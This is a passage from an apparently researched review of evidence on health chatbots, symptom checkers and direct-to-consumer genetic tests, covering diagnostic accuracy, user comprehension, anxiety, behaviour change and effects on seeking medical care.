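The objection that the models were old is weaker for diagnosis than for the choice of action. The old models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so extra medical knowledge could add little. To improve diagnosis, a newer model would need better questions or shorter, clearer answers. The old models were often wrong about the choice of action even on their own, so a model that recommended the right action more often could help people even if they used it no more skilfully.

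Critics can also object that the control group could use any source, including the NHS website, which is a strong alternative to a chatbot. The trial was therefore a fair test of whether a chatbot beat what British people already did in 2024, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot is better than nothing, or how it would compare in a country without a free and trusted health website. The chatbot groups may also have included people who had little practice with chatbots and would never have chosen to use one.

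Rebecca Payne, a GP and the study's lead medical practitioner, concludes in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". That may have been true of these models, but the trial compared them with search engines and websites, and none of the groups saw a doctor. Doctors do well on written cases too. In Levine and Mehrotra's experiment, 21 primary care doctors triaged 91% of the cases correctly, but they also had all the facts in front of them. A fair comparison would have participants describe the same scenario to a doctor, who might lose some accuracy as well.

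### Chatbots that ask the questions

Doctors deal with incomplete descriptions by taking a history, which means asking systematically about symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the one finally accepted. The paper calls the difference between what patients say and the information a model needs the "preformulation gap", and argues for testing whether models ask the key questions first.

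People seem happy to answer a chatbot's follow-up questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested Wayfinding AI, a Google chatbot that asks users for missing details. The 130 participants discussed their own health questions with it and with an ordinary version of Gemini, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, people valued being asked for details even when the answer came several messages later. The ratings do not measure whether the answers were correct.

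A much larger Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), measured accuracy. It recruited 13,917 Fitbit app users who wanted to discuss symptoms and randomly assigned them to one of five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible causes. Two of these worked from the standard questions doctors learn in training, and two chose their own.

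The researchers scored the lists against diagnoses that 1,228 participants reported receiving from a health professional. The four interviewing chatbots were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The correct diagnosis was among the top five suggestions 77.5% of the time with the standard questions and 72.1% of the time with the chatbots' own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is of about the same generation as the models in the Oxford trial. Having a chatbot ask questions can therefore recover a good deal of accuracy without a much more capable model.

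Doctors also read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. The AI's lists were more likely to contain the reported diagnosis, and its advantage was clearest where the doctors felt unsure. The doctors could not ask questions, so the study did not compare the AI with a normal consultation. The result suggests that an incomplete description handicaps a doctor at least as much as an AI.

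The study has weaknesses as a test of accuracy. Fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis, and nobody checked those diagnoses against medical records. Some people reported a diagnosis at the start of the study, so they may already have known what they had and described their symptoms accordingly. But the AI did almost as well in a separate group of 1,509 people from the general American population, listing the right diagnosis among its top five suggestions 72.6% of the time.

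Both Google papers attribute the Oxford participants' poor results mostly to the information they left out. The Oxford figures don't support this, because more accuracy was lost after the chatbot made a correct suggestion than before. Having the AI interview the user addresses the earlier loss, and that part of the gap between a model alone and a model used by a real person has probably narrowed. But SymptomAI's score depends on what the AI listed, while the Oxford score depended on what people concluded. A user given five possible causes still has to decide which to take seriously and whether to go to hospital, which may be harder than with the two or three that the Oxford chatbots typically offered.

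A newer trial in China was designed to measure people's own decisions. According to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025), researchers in Wuhan planned to enrol 6,360 adults and finished collecting data in July 2025. Each participant judged one of 48 written cases alone, then used either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. This design adds a randomly assigned control group to Levine and Mehrotra's before-and-after comparison. The record, last updated in November 2025, contains no results, but it shows that the researchers excluded chatbot users who finished in under six minutes and search users who finished in under three. If people who rush also make more mistakes, this difference could make the chatbot look better than it is.

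## What users understood, felt and changed

In most of the experiments with symptom checkers and chatbots, people judged somebody else's case. Genetic test customers learn about their own bodies, and critics feared that many would misread their results, panic, or relax when they shouldn't. Researchers have looked for these effects mainly with cohort studies, in which they question the same people before and after they get their results. These studies provide weaker evidence of cause than trials because they usually have no comparison group of similar people who weren't tested. But the participants wanted the test, and most read their results without a professional.

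### The two main cohorts

The Scripps Genomic Health Initiative began in California in October 2008. It recruited adults, mainly at health and technology companies, who bought the Navigenics Health Compass at a subsidised price. This test estimated their risk of 23 common diseases, such as type 2 diabetes and colon cancer. The researchers surveyed them before and after they received their results. The first follow-up covered 2,037 people, and the second, about a year after the results, covered 1,325.

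The Impact of Personal Genomics (PGen) Study followed people who ordered tests from 23andMe or Pathway Genomics between March and July 2012. Of the 1,464 customers who qualified for follow-up, 71% answered each of the later surveys, two weeks and six months after seeing their results (Carere, Couper and colleagues, 2014, *Design, methods, and participant characteristics of the Impact of Personal Genomics (PGen)*). University researchers ran the study with the two companies, which helped write the questions and gave access to customers and their results. The US National Institutes of Health funded it.

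### What customers understood

In the two-week survey, the PGen researchers showed customers sample reports about invented people and asked what the reports meant. On average, 1,030 customers answered 79% of the questions correctly, but scores varied widely with the type of result (Ostergren, Gornick and colleagues, 2015, *How Well Do Customers of Direct-to-Consumer Personal Genomic Testing Services Comprehend...*).

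| Sample report | Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of carrier tests for over 30 conditions | Could this woman's children inherit a variant? | 97.4% |
| Response to a statin (a cholesterol drug) | How likely is this man to have muscle problems on the drug? | 92.7% |
| Negative carrier test for cystic fibrosis | How likely is this woman to have the disease? | 67.2% |
| Alzheimer's disease | How does this woman's risk compare with the average? | 66.0% |
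| Positive carrier test for phenylketonuria | If the father is also a carrier, what is the child's chance of having the disease? | 63.6% |
| Type 2 diabetes | How does this man's genetic risk compare with the average? | 59.2% |

Some of these mistakes matter less than others. On the Alzheimer's question, the researchers counted "somewhat higher" as wrong because the right answer was "much higher". The man in the diabetes report was obese but had a slightly lower genetic risk than average. Many customers seem to have let his weight influence their answer about his genes, but 93% knew that obesity was an important risk for him whatever his genes. Somebody who made this mistake about their own report would probably be too cautious rather than not cautious enough.

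The mistake about phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder of metabolism, is more serious because it concerns the main thing a couple would need to learn from a carrier test. Each carrier passes on the faulty copy of the gene half the time, so a child of two carriers has a 1 in 4 chance of having the disease. More than a third of customers got this wrong.

Each extra correct answer on a five-question test of numeracy (ease with percentages and probabilities) raised a customer's odds of an above-average comprehension score by about 70%. People aged 60 or over had lower odds than those under 40. Customers' confidence in their own understanding of genetics did not predict their scores once the researchers accounted for customers' actual knowledge. The same study found that customers became less confident about genetics after testing. Genes2People's *Genomic testing makes consumers less confident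 in understanding genetics* calls this drop "probably okay". It could even be an improvement if people had overestimated how much they knew.

The largest difference was between the two companies. After the researchers adjusted for education, numeracy and other characteristics, the odds of a high score were about 13 times as high for one company's customers as for the other's. Each group saw its own company's style of report, so report design may matter more than who reads it. Ostergren and colleagues did not say which company did better, because they had agreed not to publish differences that either could use in marketing. The agreement helped make the study possible, but it meant that buyers could not learn the finding that would have been most useful to them.

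PGen's customers were unusually well prepared, since four in five had a degree and their average numeracy score was 4.7 out of 5. A survey by Leighton and colleagues gives some idea of how other people might do. They showed four sample results about colorectal cancer, heart disease and skin cancer to 145 members of the public recruited through Facebook and to 171 genetic counsellors. Between 58% and 72% of the public respondents interpreted each result correctly. The counsellors were more accurate and thought the results much less useful. Most of the public respondents rated the results easy to understand, so people who misread a report may see no reason to ask for help.

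*The Patient in Precision Medicine* (Wynn, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a review of ten studies of materials written for patients, describes even the Facebook sample as young and well educated. In one of the ten studies, 869 people were sent a letter about how their genes affect the way they process many common drugs. A third of them said they did not understand the result. Two-thirds understood the letter, which summarised a full report on the clinic's website, and just over half understood the report itself.

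The FDA later issued a regulation that set a pass mark for how well people understand consumer reports on genetic health risks. Companies must test their reports on people of varied ages and education who have never used the product. These people get some educational material first, then answer questions in a limited time. For each concept tested, such as what a negative result means, at least 90% of the answers normally have to be correct. When customers in the PGen study answered 13 questions about the older reports, only four questions reached 90% correct.

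This comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that the rule required a real improvement. A report can still pass when up to one reader in ten misunderstands an important point. With hundreds of thousands of customers, that would be tens of thousands of people.

### Anxiety and distress

Customers' anxiety did not rise in either cohort. *Impact of direct-to-consumer genomic testing at long term follow-up*, by Bloss, Wineinger and colleagues, also reports no measurable change in diet or exercise in the Scripps cohort. The scores below come from the 2017 review by Stewart and colleagues, and none of the differences is statistically significant.

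| Scripps participants' average score | Before results | About one year after |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (below 39 counts as low) | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| Fat in the diet | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| Leisure-time exercise | 27.9 | 29.8 |

The Scripps researchers also asked about distress caused by the test itself, such as intrusive thoughts about the result or efforts to avoid thinking about it. At the first follow-up, about 10% of people reported at least some distress, and 2.8% reported enough to be clinically relevant. A year after the results, the shares had fallen to about 3% and 0.3%.

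In PGen, 15.8% of customers screened positive for an anxiety disorder before their results and 14.5% did six months later, a difference that could be due to chance. About 42% had at least some regret about taking the test, but only 2.6% scored above 40 on a regret scale from 0 to 100. In a smaller survey of 189 customers of various companies, 15% said their results had made them less anxious about their health, and 1.6% said their results had made them more anxious.

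Stewart and colleagues reviewed 11 studies with a total of 6,672 participants and concluded that there was little or no evidence of serious psychological harm. They did not calculate an average effect on anxiety because the studies measured it in too many different ways. The results of the randomised trials of genetic counselling are consistent with their conclusion.

### Why most customers stayed calm

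Most results gave customers little to be distressed about. The PGen researchers counted a cancer result as "elevated" if the customer's genes raised the risk by 20% or more. A 20% increase would raise a man's lifetime risk of prostate cancer from the average of 18% to about 22%. Even with this low threshold, most customers got an average result for any given cancer.

Customers seem to have understood that these were small differences. In *The impact of direct-to-consumer personal genomic testing on perceived risk*, Carere, VanderWeele and colleagues (2015) asked them to rate their chances of four cancers on a five-step scale from "much lower than average" to "much higher than average". Two weeks after getting their results, men told they had an elevated risk of prostate cancer had raised their rating by an average of 0.77 of a step, while men told their risk was average had lowered theirs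 by 0.21. For each of the four cancers, fewer than 4% of customers changed their rating by three steps or more.

Individual reactions were more mixed. Of the 76 men with an elevated result for prostate cancer, 59% raised their rating, 25% left it unchanged and 16% lowered it. Some of those who lowered it may have expected a worse result, perhaps because a relative had the disease. Others may have misread the report or answered a vague question differently the second time.

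People also tend to react less badly to a risk they think they can control. In the Scripps cohort, distress was higher among people at high genetic risk who felt they could do little about the disease. Those at high risk who thought they could control their most feared disease through their lifestyle were the least anxious.

People have also coped well with worse news, so a modest risk and a sense of control can't be the whole explanation. Hood, Lovejoy and Price (2015), in *Integrating big data and actionable health coaching to optimize wellness*, call it a "common myth" that healthy people become anxious or depressed when they learn of a raised risk for an untreatable disease. They cite a trial in which people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease either learned their *APOE* result or did not. Over the following year the groups did not differ in anxiety or depression, even when the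 result was the high-risk form of the gene. The three were running a project that gave healthy people large amounts of health data, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but the trial supports them. However, its participants already had reason to think about the disease, and someone who adds a health report to an ancestry test out of curiosity may be less prepared.

A *BRCA* result can also be much more shocking than a slightly raised risk of diabetes. In interviews for *Test-takers' perspectives on consumer genetic testing for hereditary cancer risk*, 20 participants said the company's information was clear. But one described feeling shocked, unprepared or overwhelmed on seeing the result, and another had not appreciated how serious the risks were. Interviews like these can't show how common such reactions are, and neither can the Scripps cohort, because its test did not look for *BRCA*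 variants.

### Who and what the cohorts missed

The Scripps participants were well placed to cope with their results. Their median household income was between $100,000 and $149,000, about 85% were White, and most had some postgraduate education. They could talk to a Navigenics counsellor for free, and the company contacted some customers because of their results. Only about one in ten had spoken to a counsellor by the first follow-up, so counselling can't be the main reason the rest stayed calm, although it may have helped the people who needed it most.

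Dropout is a bigger problem, because only 36% of the 3,639 people enrolled answered the survey at one year. If 5% of the 2,314 who didn't answer were seriously distressed, the rate for everyone enrolled would be about 3.3%, roughly ten times the 0.3% that the survey found. Nobody knows the true figure. Upset people may avoid a questionnaire about the test that upset them, or they may be more likely than others to answer it so that they can complain.

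PGen kept more of its participants, but fewer people joined. 23andMe invited 3,900 customers who had already agreed to take part in research, and 947 joined and qualified for follow-up. Pathway found many of its customers through an email to members of PatientsLikeMe, a social network for people with health conditions, and offered them the test for $25. These customers may have been more used to bad medical news than ordinary buyers.

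General anxiety scales can also miss a specific worry. In the MedSeq Project trial, doctors gave 200 patients a review of their family history, either alone or with genome sequencing results. Christensen, Schonman and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral and psychological impact of genome sequencing*, found very similar average anxiety and depression scores in the two groups. But 39% of the sequenced patients reported worry about their results immediately afterwards, against 22% of the others. The difference had gone by six weeks. The cohorts were first surveyed weeks or months after getting their results, so those surveys could easily have missed short-lived worry.

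This evidence makes widespread, lasting distress from the usual consumer reports very unlikely. The evidence on rare severe reactions is much weaker. If the Scripps figure of 2.8% applied to all customers, 28,000 of every million people tested would be distressed at first, and we can't tell from the study how many of them would have been distressed without a test.

### What customers changed

About a quarter of customers say that they live more healthily after a test. Stewart and colleagues combined the studies that had asked:

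| Change that people reported | Share of people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any healthier behaviour | 24% | 15–34% |
| Better diet | 16% | 0–38% |
| More exercise | 12% | 10–14% |
| Quit smoking (smokers only) | 19% | 13–25% |

These figures probably overstate what the tests achieved, because hardly any of the studies had a comparison group and many people change their habits in any six-month period. In MedSeq, 36% of the patients who had only a family history review reported a change in their health behaviour, compared with 48% of those who also had their genome sequenced. The trial was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference. The interval for diet is so wide because results varied between studies. In one survey, 33% of customers said they had become more careful about what they ate, and in another, 13% reported a healthier diet.

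People may also report changes they only intended to make. The Scripps participants answered detailed questionnaires about what they ate and how much they exercised, and their average scores hardly changed. Stewart and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials, which found that telling people their genetic risk did not change their behaviour. They also cite a separate analysis in which genetic testing helped people quit smoking at first, but the benefit had disappeared by six months.

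The companies hoped that customers would look after themselves better, and critics feared mass anxiety. Both predictions have held up about equally poorly. Both groups assumed that a slightly higher or lower number would affect people much more than it did.

### After a low-risk result

Reassurance is a benefit if it is accurate and relieves a worry. Covolo and colleagues describe a study in which 88% of participants felt reassured by their results, including results that showed a low risk. But reassurance can do harm if people take a low genetic risk as a reason to ignore everything else that affects their health.

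A small trial in South Korea looked for changes in what people ate. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in anxiety and depression levels and meat intake*, recruited 100 healthy adults aged 25 to 35 and tested genes linked to body weight and blood fats. They randomly assigned 65 people to learn their results at the start and 35 to learn them at the end. In the first group, 32 people had a low genetic risk and 33 had a high one. Everyone kept a three-day food diary at the start, at three months and at six months.

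The clearest changes were in the men. After three months, men who knew they were at low risk were eating an average of 49 grams more meat a day than before, and their anxiety and depression scores had fallen. Men who knew they were at high risk were eating 52 grams less, and men who did not know their results were eating about the same as before. The women's meat intake and mood did not differ between the groups.

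This is thin evidence for the effect that critics predicted. Only 16 men had a low-risk result. The difference in meat intake between the groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers had compared many foods, in both sexes and at two follow-ups, so a few striking differences were likely to appear by chance. The low-risk group had also started with higher depression scores than the people who were not told their results, and unusually high scores tend to fall anyway. Even after the increase, the low-risk men ate less meat than the average Korean man in his twenties.

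The trial also randomised who learned their result, but the comparison group mixed people of low and high risk. The fairest test of reassurance would compare low-risk people who know their result with low-risk people who don't.

Among the sequenced patients in MedSeq, the odds of reporting a healthier habit rose by 52% with each additional condition for which they had a high genetic risk. Yet the sequenced group as a whole did not clearly change more than the comparison group. Christensen and colleagues suggest that low-risk results may have falsely reassured some patients and cancelled out part of the benefit, but they did not test this. The patients also heard their results from a doctor, who could warn them against reading too much into good news, whereas customers at home would have had only the report.

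Neither study shows that false reassurance is common. The cohort studies were poorly suited to detecting it because they mostly measured distress and average changes in habits. If high-risk customers ate slightly better and low-risk customers slightly worse, the average could stay the same. However, the Scripps researchers checked whether genetic risk was related to diet or exercise a year later and found no clear link overall, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind for common diseases.

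### Anxious people and repeated searching

Scripps participants who spoke to a Navigenics counsellor were more anxious and distressed afterwards than those who didn't. This is probably because worried people were keener to talk to a counsellor, though the counsellors may have alarmed them. In PGen, customers who screened positive for anxiety before seeing their results were more likely to discuss those results with a health professional.

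"Cyberchondria" is a popular name for repeatedly searching symptoms online in a way that makes a person more worried about their health. In a 2019 meta-analysis, McMullan and colleagues found that people with more health anxiety tend to search more for health information. Here too, the cause is unclear. Searching may make people anxious, anxiety may make them search, or a new symptom may cause both.

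A single search did not make people more anxious in Levine and Mehrotra's experiment, but they were looking up the symptoms of an imaginary relative. An average over thousands of people could also hide a minority who became very worried, and the effect of one search is weak evidence for the effect of searching habitually.

For people with health anxiety, the main concern is the habit of checking. A man who fears that his headaches mean a brain tumour reads that tumours are rare and feels better, but an hour later he wonders whether his headaches are different and searches again. Each moment of relief can strengthen the urge to check, even when the answer is accurate, so therapists who treat health anxiety often help patients to check less and ask for reassurance less often.

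An AI assistant could make this cycle easier to keep up than a search engine does. It is available all night, answers the exact worry the user types, and may give different advice if the user rewords the question. It can also introduce a new fear. The ChatGPT user in the German interviews became less sure that a problem was minor after reading the worst diagnoses first. A GP who sees a patient about the same headache for the fifth time may realise that the anxiety needs treatment. An assistant could recognise this too if it kept a record of earlier conversations and its developers had designed it to look for repeated worries.

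The calm reaction of most genetic-test customers is therefore a poor guide to how anxious people will fare with AI assistants. Customers usually get one result and think about it less over time, while symptoms come back and the user can always ask again. To find out whether assistants make health anxiety worse, researchers would need to follow anxious users for weeks and count how often they check, because each conversation could look helpful even as the user checked more often.

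## Whether people sought more or less care

Critics of consumer genetic tests and symptom checkers feared that worried people might fill clinics with unnecessary appointments, and that falsely reassured people might stay away when they needed a doctor. Researchers have looked for these effects with three measures. The weakest is what people say they plan to do. The visits people report are better evidence, but they may misremember them. Visits in medical or insurance records are the most reliable, but even these need a comparison group, because many people turn to a tool when they are already thinking of seeing a doctor.

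### What people planned to do

People who take a genetic test often plan to discuss their results with a doctor but don't. In *Consumer Perceptions of Interactions With Primary Care Providers*, van der Wouden, Carere and colleagues (2016) followed 1,026 customers in the PGen cohort. Before seeing their results, 57% planned to discuss them with their primary care provider. Six months later, 27% said they had done so, and another 8% had discussed them only with another health professional.

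Among customers who had told no professional, about 42% thought the results weren't important enough to share, and 38% meant to share them but hadn't had time. Only 8.5% were worried about the results entering their medical record. Delay therefore explains some of the nondisclosure. In the Scripps cohort, the share who had told a health professional rose from 26.5% at the first follow-up to more than a third by the end of a year.

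Much of the evidence on symptom checkers also concerns what people plan to do. *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients' Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019) used data from Buoy, a free American symptom checker that asks people, before and after giving advice, where they intend to seek care. Among those who gave a definite answer both times, 32% chose less urgent care afterwards, 65% kept to their plan and 4% chose more urgent care. The share of all users who were unsure what to do fell from 34% to 21%, which is a benefit if the advice was sound.

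The 32% probably overstates the change. People could choose "self-treatment" or "watch and wait" only after using the tool, so anyone who already meant to wait had to give a different answer at first and could then appear to have become less cautious. The data also cover only the 12% of sessions in which people answered both questions, or about 7% of all sessions after excluding people who were unsure.

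*Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* found a smaller shift in the same direction among patients at a British general practice who used the symptom checker Ada. After using it, 12.8% said they would seek less urgent care and 1.2% said they would seek more urgent care. Neither study checked whether the advice was right, so some of the people who chose less urgent care may have needed the care they had first planned.

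### What people said they did

Van Steijvoort, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing behavior and health care utilization following direct-to-consumer genetic testing*, reviewed 28 studies of genetic test customers and found that between 1% and 57% shared their results with a professional, with a median of 30%. People's reasons for testing explain part of this range. *Consumer use and response to online third‐party raw DNA interpretation services* surveyed people who had put their raw data through interpretation websites and found that 47% of those with mainly health motives told a medical provider, compared with 9% of those interested mainly in their ancestry.

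Whether customers tell a doctor about their results seems to depend less on the results than on why they bought the test. In the PGen study, customers who told a doctor and customers who told nobody had both received an "elevated" risk for about 20% of the conditions tested, but more of those who told their primary care provider had bought the test to improve their health.

The testing company may also have affected whether customers told their primary care provider. About 33% of Pathway's customers did, compared with 24% of 23andMe's. In its reports, Pathway advised customers with a raised risk to talk to a doctor about a prevention plan, which may have prompted some visits. But many Pathway customers came from PatientsLikeMe, and they may also have had more appointments where they could raise the subject.

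Follow-up tests cost more than discussing a result during an appointment, and far fewer people have them. Van Steijvoort and colleagues report that 11% of PGen customers had a test, examination or procedure because of their results. In another survey, 10% of respondents had follow-up laboratory tests. The rate was 26% among those who had told a health professional about their results and 2% among those who hadn't. Doctors' decisions may account for much of this difference, although people who want more tests are also more likely to see a doctor.

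Some of this extra care is valuable, but some of it follows up false alarms. Van Steijvoort and colleagues describe interviews with 11 women who had learned from a consumer test that they carried a *BRCA* variant. One had had her breasts removed to prevent cancer, and three more planned to. The women's results also led to 30 tests among their relatives, which found 13 more carriers, one of whom had early-stage breast cancer. In Australia, genetics services tried to confirm consumer results for 34 patients and found that only three were correct.

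The total burden on health services looks small so far. Eleven Australian genetics services received 114 referrals about consumer tests over roughly ten years. But demand has grown. In a 2017 survey, 40% of American genetic counsellors had seen at least one person solely to go over consumer test results.

People don't always follow a symptom checker's advice, even when it is urgent. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker* reports a survey of users in which 14 of the 26 people told to go to an emergency department said they went. The other 12 may have ignored good advice or sensibly dismissed a false alarm.

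### Recorded visits after a genetic test

The best evidence on genetic tests and doctor's visits comes from the Multiplex Initiative, in which an American health plan offered healthy adults aged 25 to 40 a free test of their risk of eight common conditions. According to Stewart and colleagues, researchers compared use of care in the 12 months before and after testing and found no significant difference between those who took the test and those who didn't, either in the number of doctor's visits or in the share of people who had laboratory tests or procedures.

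Only 217 of the 1,599 people often quoted as the study's total took the test, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2012). The comparison group was everyone else, who had chosen not to be tested or had dropped out earlier. They saw doctors slightly less often than the testers even before the test. The researchers compared the change in each group's visits, which deals with that difference better than comparing only the visits after the test.

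This is good evidence against a surge in visits after a test for modest risks, but participants also had human help. Within ten days of posting their results, a research educator phoned them to explain the results and answer questions. Only 1% of those followed up told a health professional about their results within three months, and Stewart and colleagues suggest that the call may have made a doctor's visit unnecessary. If so, a short conversation with someone who isn't a doctor may be an inexpensive way to prevent extra appointments.

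The few people with the worst results could also have seen their doctors more often without noticeably changing the average. Reid, one of the researchers, said the study couldn't show whether those at highest risk did.

A positive *BRCA* result is much more serious, yet it didn't clearly increase total outpatient visits in a study of 59 women who learned their results through a health system's screening programme. *Healthcare Utilization and Costs after Receiving a Positive BRCA1/2 Result* reports that they averaged 7.37 visits before the result and 6.93 after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The reasons for the visits could still have changed. With so few women and no comparison group, the study can't rule out a moderate rise or fall.

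### NHS 111 Online

England has tested a symptom checker on a national scale. People with an urgent problem can phone NHS 111 and have an adviser take them through computer-guided questions, or answer similar questions themselves on NHS 111 Online. The health service hoped the website would reduce phone calls and steer people with minor problems away from emergency care.

Turner, Knowles and Simpson (2021), in *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, examined monthly figures from 18 areas before and after the website's launch. For every 1,000 online contacts, the number of calls that advisers triaged rose by 1.3%, a change that could be due to chance. If people were using the website instead of the phone, the number should have fallen, as it did in four of the areas.

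Turner and colleagues then added together the advice given by phone and online:

| Combined advice from both services | Change per 1,000 online contacts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | +6.7% | 3.5% to 10.0% |
| Go to an emergency department | +5.0% | 1.0% to 9.2% |
| Contact primary care | +5.1% | 2.7% to 7.6% |
| No service needed | +3.4% | 0.2% to 6.7% |

These figures count recommendations, not hospital visits, so they don't show that the website sent more people to hospital. Some users would have gone whatever the website told them. The totals would also have risen if the website had given the same mix of advice as the phone line, because online contacts were added to a steady number of calls. Even advice to use no service became more common, which fits this explanation. The website probably reached people who would not have phoned, or gave some callers a second opinion.

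When the researchers allowed for a curved trend over time, the effect on emergency department advice changed direction and was no longer significant. The study also had no comparison areas without the website, so something else could have caused the changes.

In a survey of 3,728 website users and 795 callers, Turner and colleagues found that 67.5% of website users said they had fully followed the advice, compared with 88% of callers. Within a week, 31% of website users had contacted no health service, compared with 16% of callers. Website users were also less likely to have contacted emergency services. People chose which service to use, and those with milder problems may have preferred the website, so these differences aren't necessarily due to the lack of a human adviser.

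Still, it would be worrying if many of the people who contacted nobody had been advised to seek care. The website seldom recommends self-care. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* covers 661,987 sessions in April 2024, some years after the survey. About 21% ended with advice to call an ambulance or get emergency treatment, 43% with advice to contact primary care and 8% with advice on self-care.

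Records of the phone service suggest that people overstate how closely they follow advice. *Modelling NHS England 111 demand for primary care services* reports that only 47.6% of callers whom NHS 111 directed to primary care made it their next contact with the health service. This isn't directly comparable with the 88% in the survey, which covered every kind of advice, but the gap is large. Some callers may have recovered, and others may have failed to get an appointment and perhaps gone to hospital instead. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* also cites earlier evidence that callers often don't follow the advice.

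People don't always follow advice, even when it comes from a human adviser. If a website doesn't reduce phone calls, the health service has to pay for both the website and the phone line. Turner and colleagues estimate that running both costs more than the phone line alone unless at least 38% of phone contacts move online.

### AI assistants

KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in early 2026 about using AI chatbots for health. In the past year, 32% had used one for health information or advice, including 29% who had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. More than half of those who asked about physical health wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor or get other care.

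The most common major reason for using AI was to get a quick answer (65% of users). Other major reasons were wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional (41%) and feeling more comfortable asking in private (36%). Cost was a major reason for 19%, and not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment was a major reason for 18%.

Of the people who consulted AI about their physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other professional. For mental health the figure was 42%. Younger people were less likely to follow up. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had used it without seeing a professional afterwards, so nearly six in ten of these users didn't follow up.

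PBS concludes from polls by KFF and others that AI hasn't stopped people seeking professional care, since about eight in ten adults still asked a health professional for information in the past year. That rules out a wholesale switch to chatbots but not a smaller effect, because a person can see a doctor about one problem and skip an appointment about another on a chatbot's advice. One user PBS interviewed, an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week, asks ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot whether a problem is worth taking time off for. Her answer to KFF's question about follow-up would depend on both what the chatbots told her and how ill she was, and the poll doesn't measure these separately.

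Companies' usage data can show what people ask but not what they do next. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five concerned someone's own symptoms or condition, and such questions were more common in the evening and at night. Researchers would need to link conversations to medical records to find out whether the answers changed anyone's use of care. Winn and colleagues recommended this kind of linking for symptom checkers in 2019.

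### When the alternative is no advice

A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* argues that patients turn to chatbots because health systems have failed to give them access to care, according to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026). If so, comparing a chatbot with a doctor can be unfair, because many users have no doctor to ask.

This argument fits some groups well. Among AI users under 30 in KFF's poll, 38% said that lacking a provider or an appointment was a major reason for using AI, and among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said they couldn't afford to see a provider. Even a free service can be hard to reach. In 2022, nearly 3.7 million callers to NHS 111, about 18% of the total, hung up before speaking to an adviser, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*.

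Cost and lack of access don't explain most use. About four in five of the AI users KFF surveyed did not give cost as a major reason, and about the same share did not give lack of access. Insured and uninsured people were about equally likely to use AI for physical health. The case that these barriers drive use is stronger for mental health, for which 30% of uninsured adults had used AI, compared with 14% of insured adults.

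People without a doctor also have other sources of advice. In the poll, 68% of adults had looked for health information with a search engine, so for many of them it is fairer to compare a chatbot with an ordinary search, as the Oxford trial did. People who get no advice may also still get care. Someone with chest pain and no doctor might go straight to an emergency department unless a chatbot persuades them not to.

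### How a tool can cut visits and miss more emergencies

The right comparison matters because the same tool can help one group and harm another. In an invented example, 10,000 people develop new symptoms and 100 of them have an emergency. Without a tool, 90 of those 100 would go to an emergency department, and so would 1,000 of the 9,900 without an emergency.

Now suppose everyone consults a tool that recognises 90% of emergencies. It wrongly reassures 9 of the 90 people who would have gone to hospital, and all 9 stay at home. It correctly advises 9 of the 10 who would have stayed at home to go, but only 4 of them do. So 85 emergency patients reach hospital (90 − 9 + 4). Among people without an emergency, 400 who would have gone stay at home because of the tool's advice, and 100 who would have stayed at home go.

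| Assumed numbers | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| People with an emergency who go to hospital | 90 | 85 |
| People with an emergency who stay at home | 10 | 15 |
| Other people who go to hospital | 1,000 | 700 |
| Total hospital visits | 1,090 | 785 |

Visits fall by 28%, but missed emergencies rise by half. The tool does harm even though it is right about 90% of emergencies, because most people with an emergency were already going to hospital. Its mistakes can keep some of them at home, and its correct advice can help only the 10 who would not have gone.

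Among people with poor access to care, the tool can instead reduce missed emergencies. Suppose only 40 of the 100 people with an emergency would have gone to hospital without it. The tool wrongly reassures 4 of them, who stay at home. It tells 54 of the other 60 to go, and 24 do if they follow its advice at the same rate as before. The number who reach hospital rises from 40 to 60, so missed emergencies fall from 60 to 40. On these assumptions, the tool reduces missed emergencies whenever fewer than 80% of people with an emergency would have gone without it.

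The real figures could be better or worse. Some people would ignore false reassurance, and others would go to hospital later, when they got sicker. A more accurate tool would also do less harm. A more cautious tool would too, though it would save fewer visits.

A study could easily miss the harm in the first example. With 10,000 people in each group, the fall in visits would be obvious, but a difference between 10 and 15 missed emergencies could well be due to chance. People who stayed at home wouldn't appear in a count of visits, so researchers would also have to look for later hospital admissions and deaths. They could ask users what they plan to do before they see any advice, as Buoy does, and then check their medical records. This would show whether the people who changed their plans were the ones who could safely stay at home.

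## Overconfident answers and misplaced trust

False reassurance is more dangerous when it sounds certain and the reader believes it. An AI assistant is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than its accuracy justifies.

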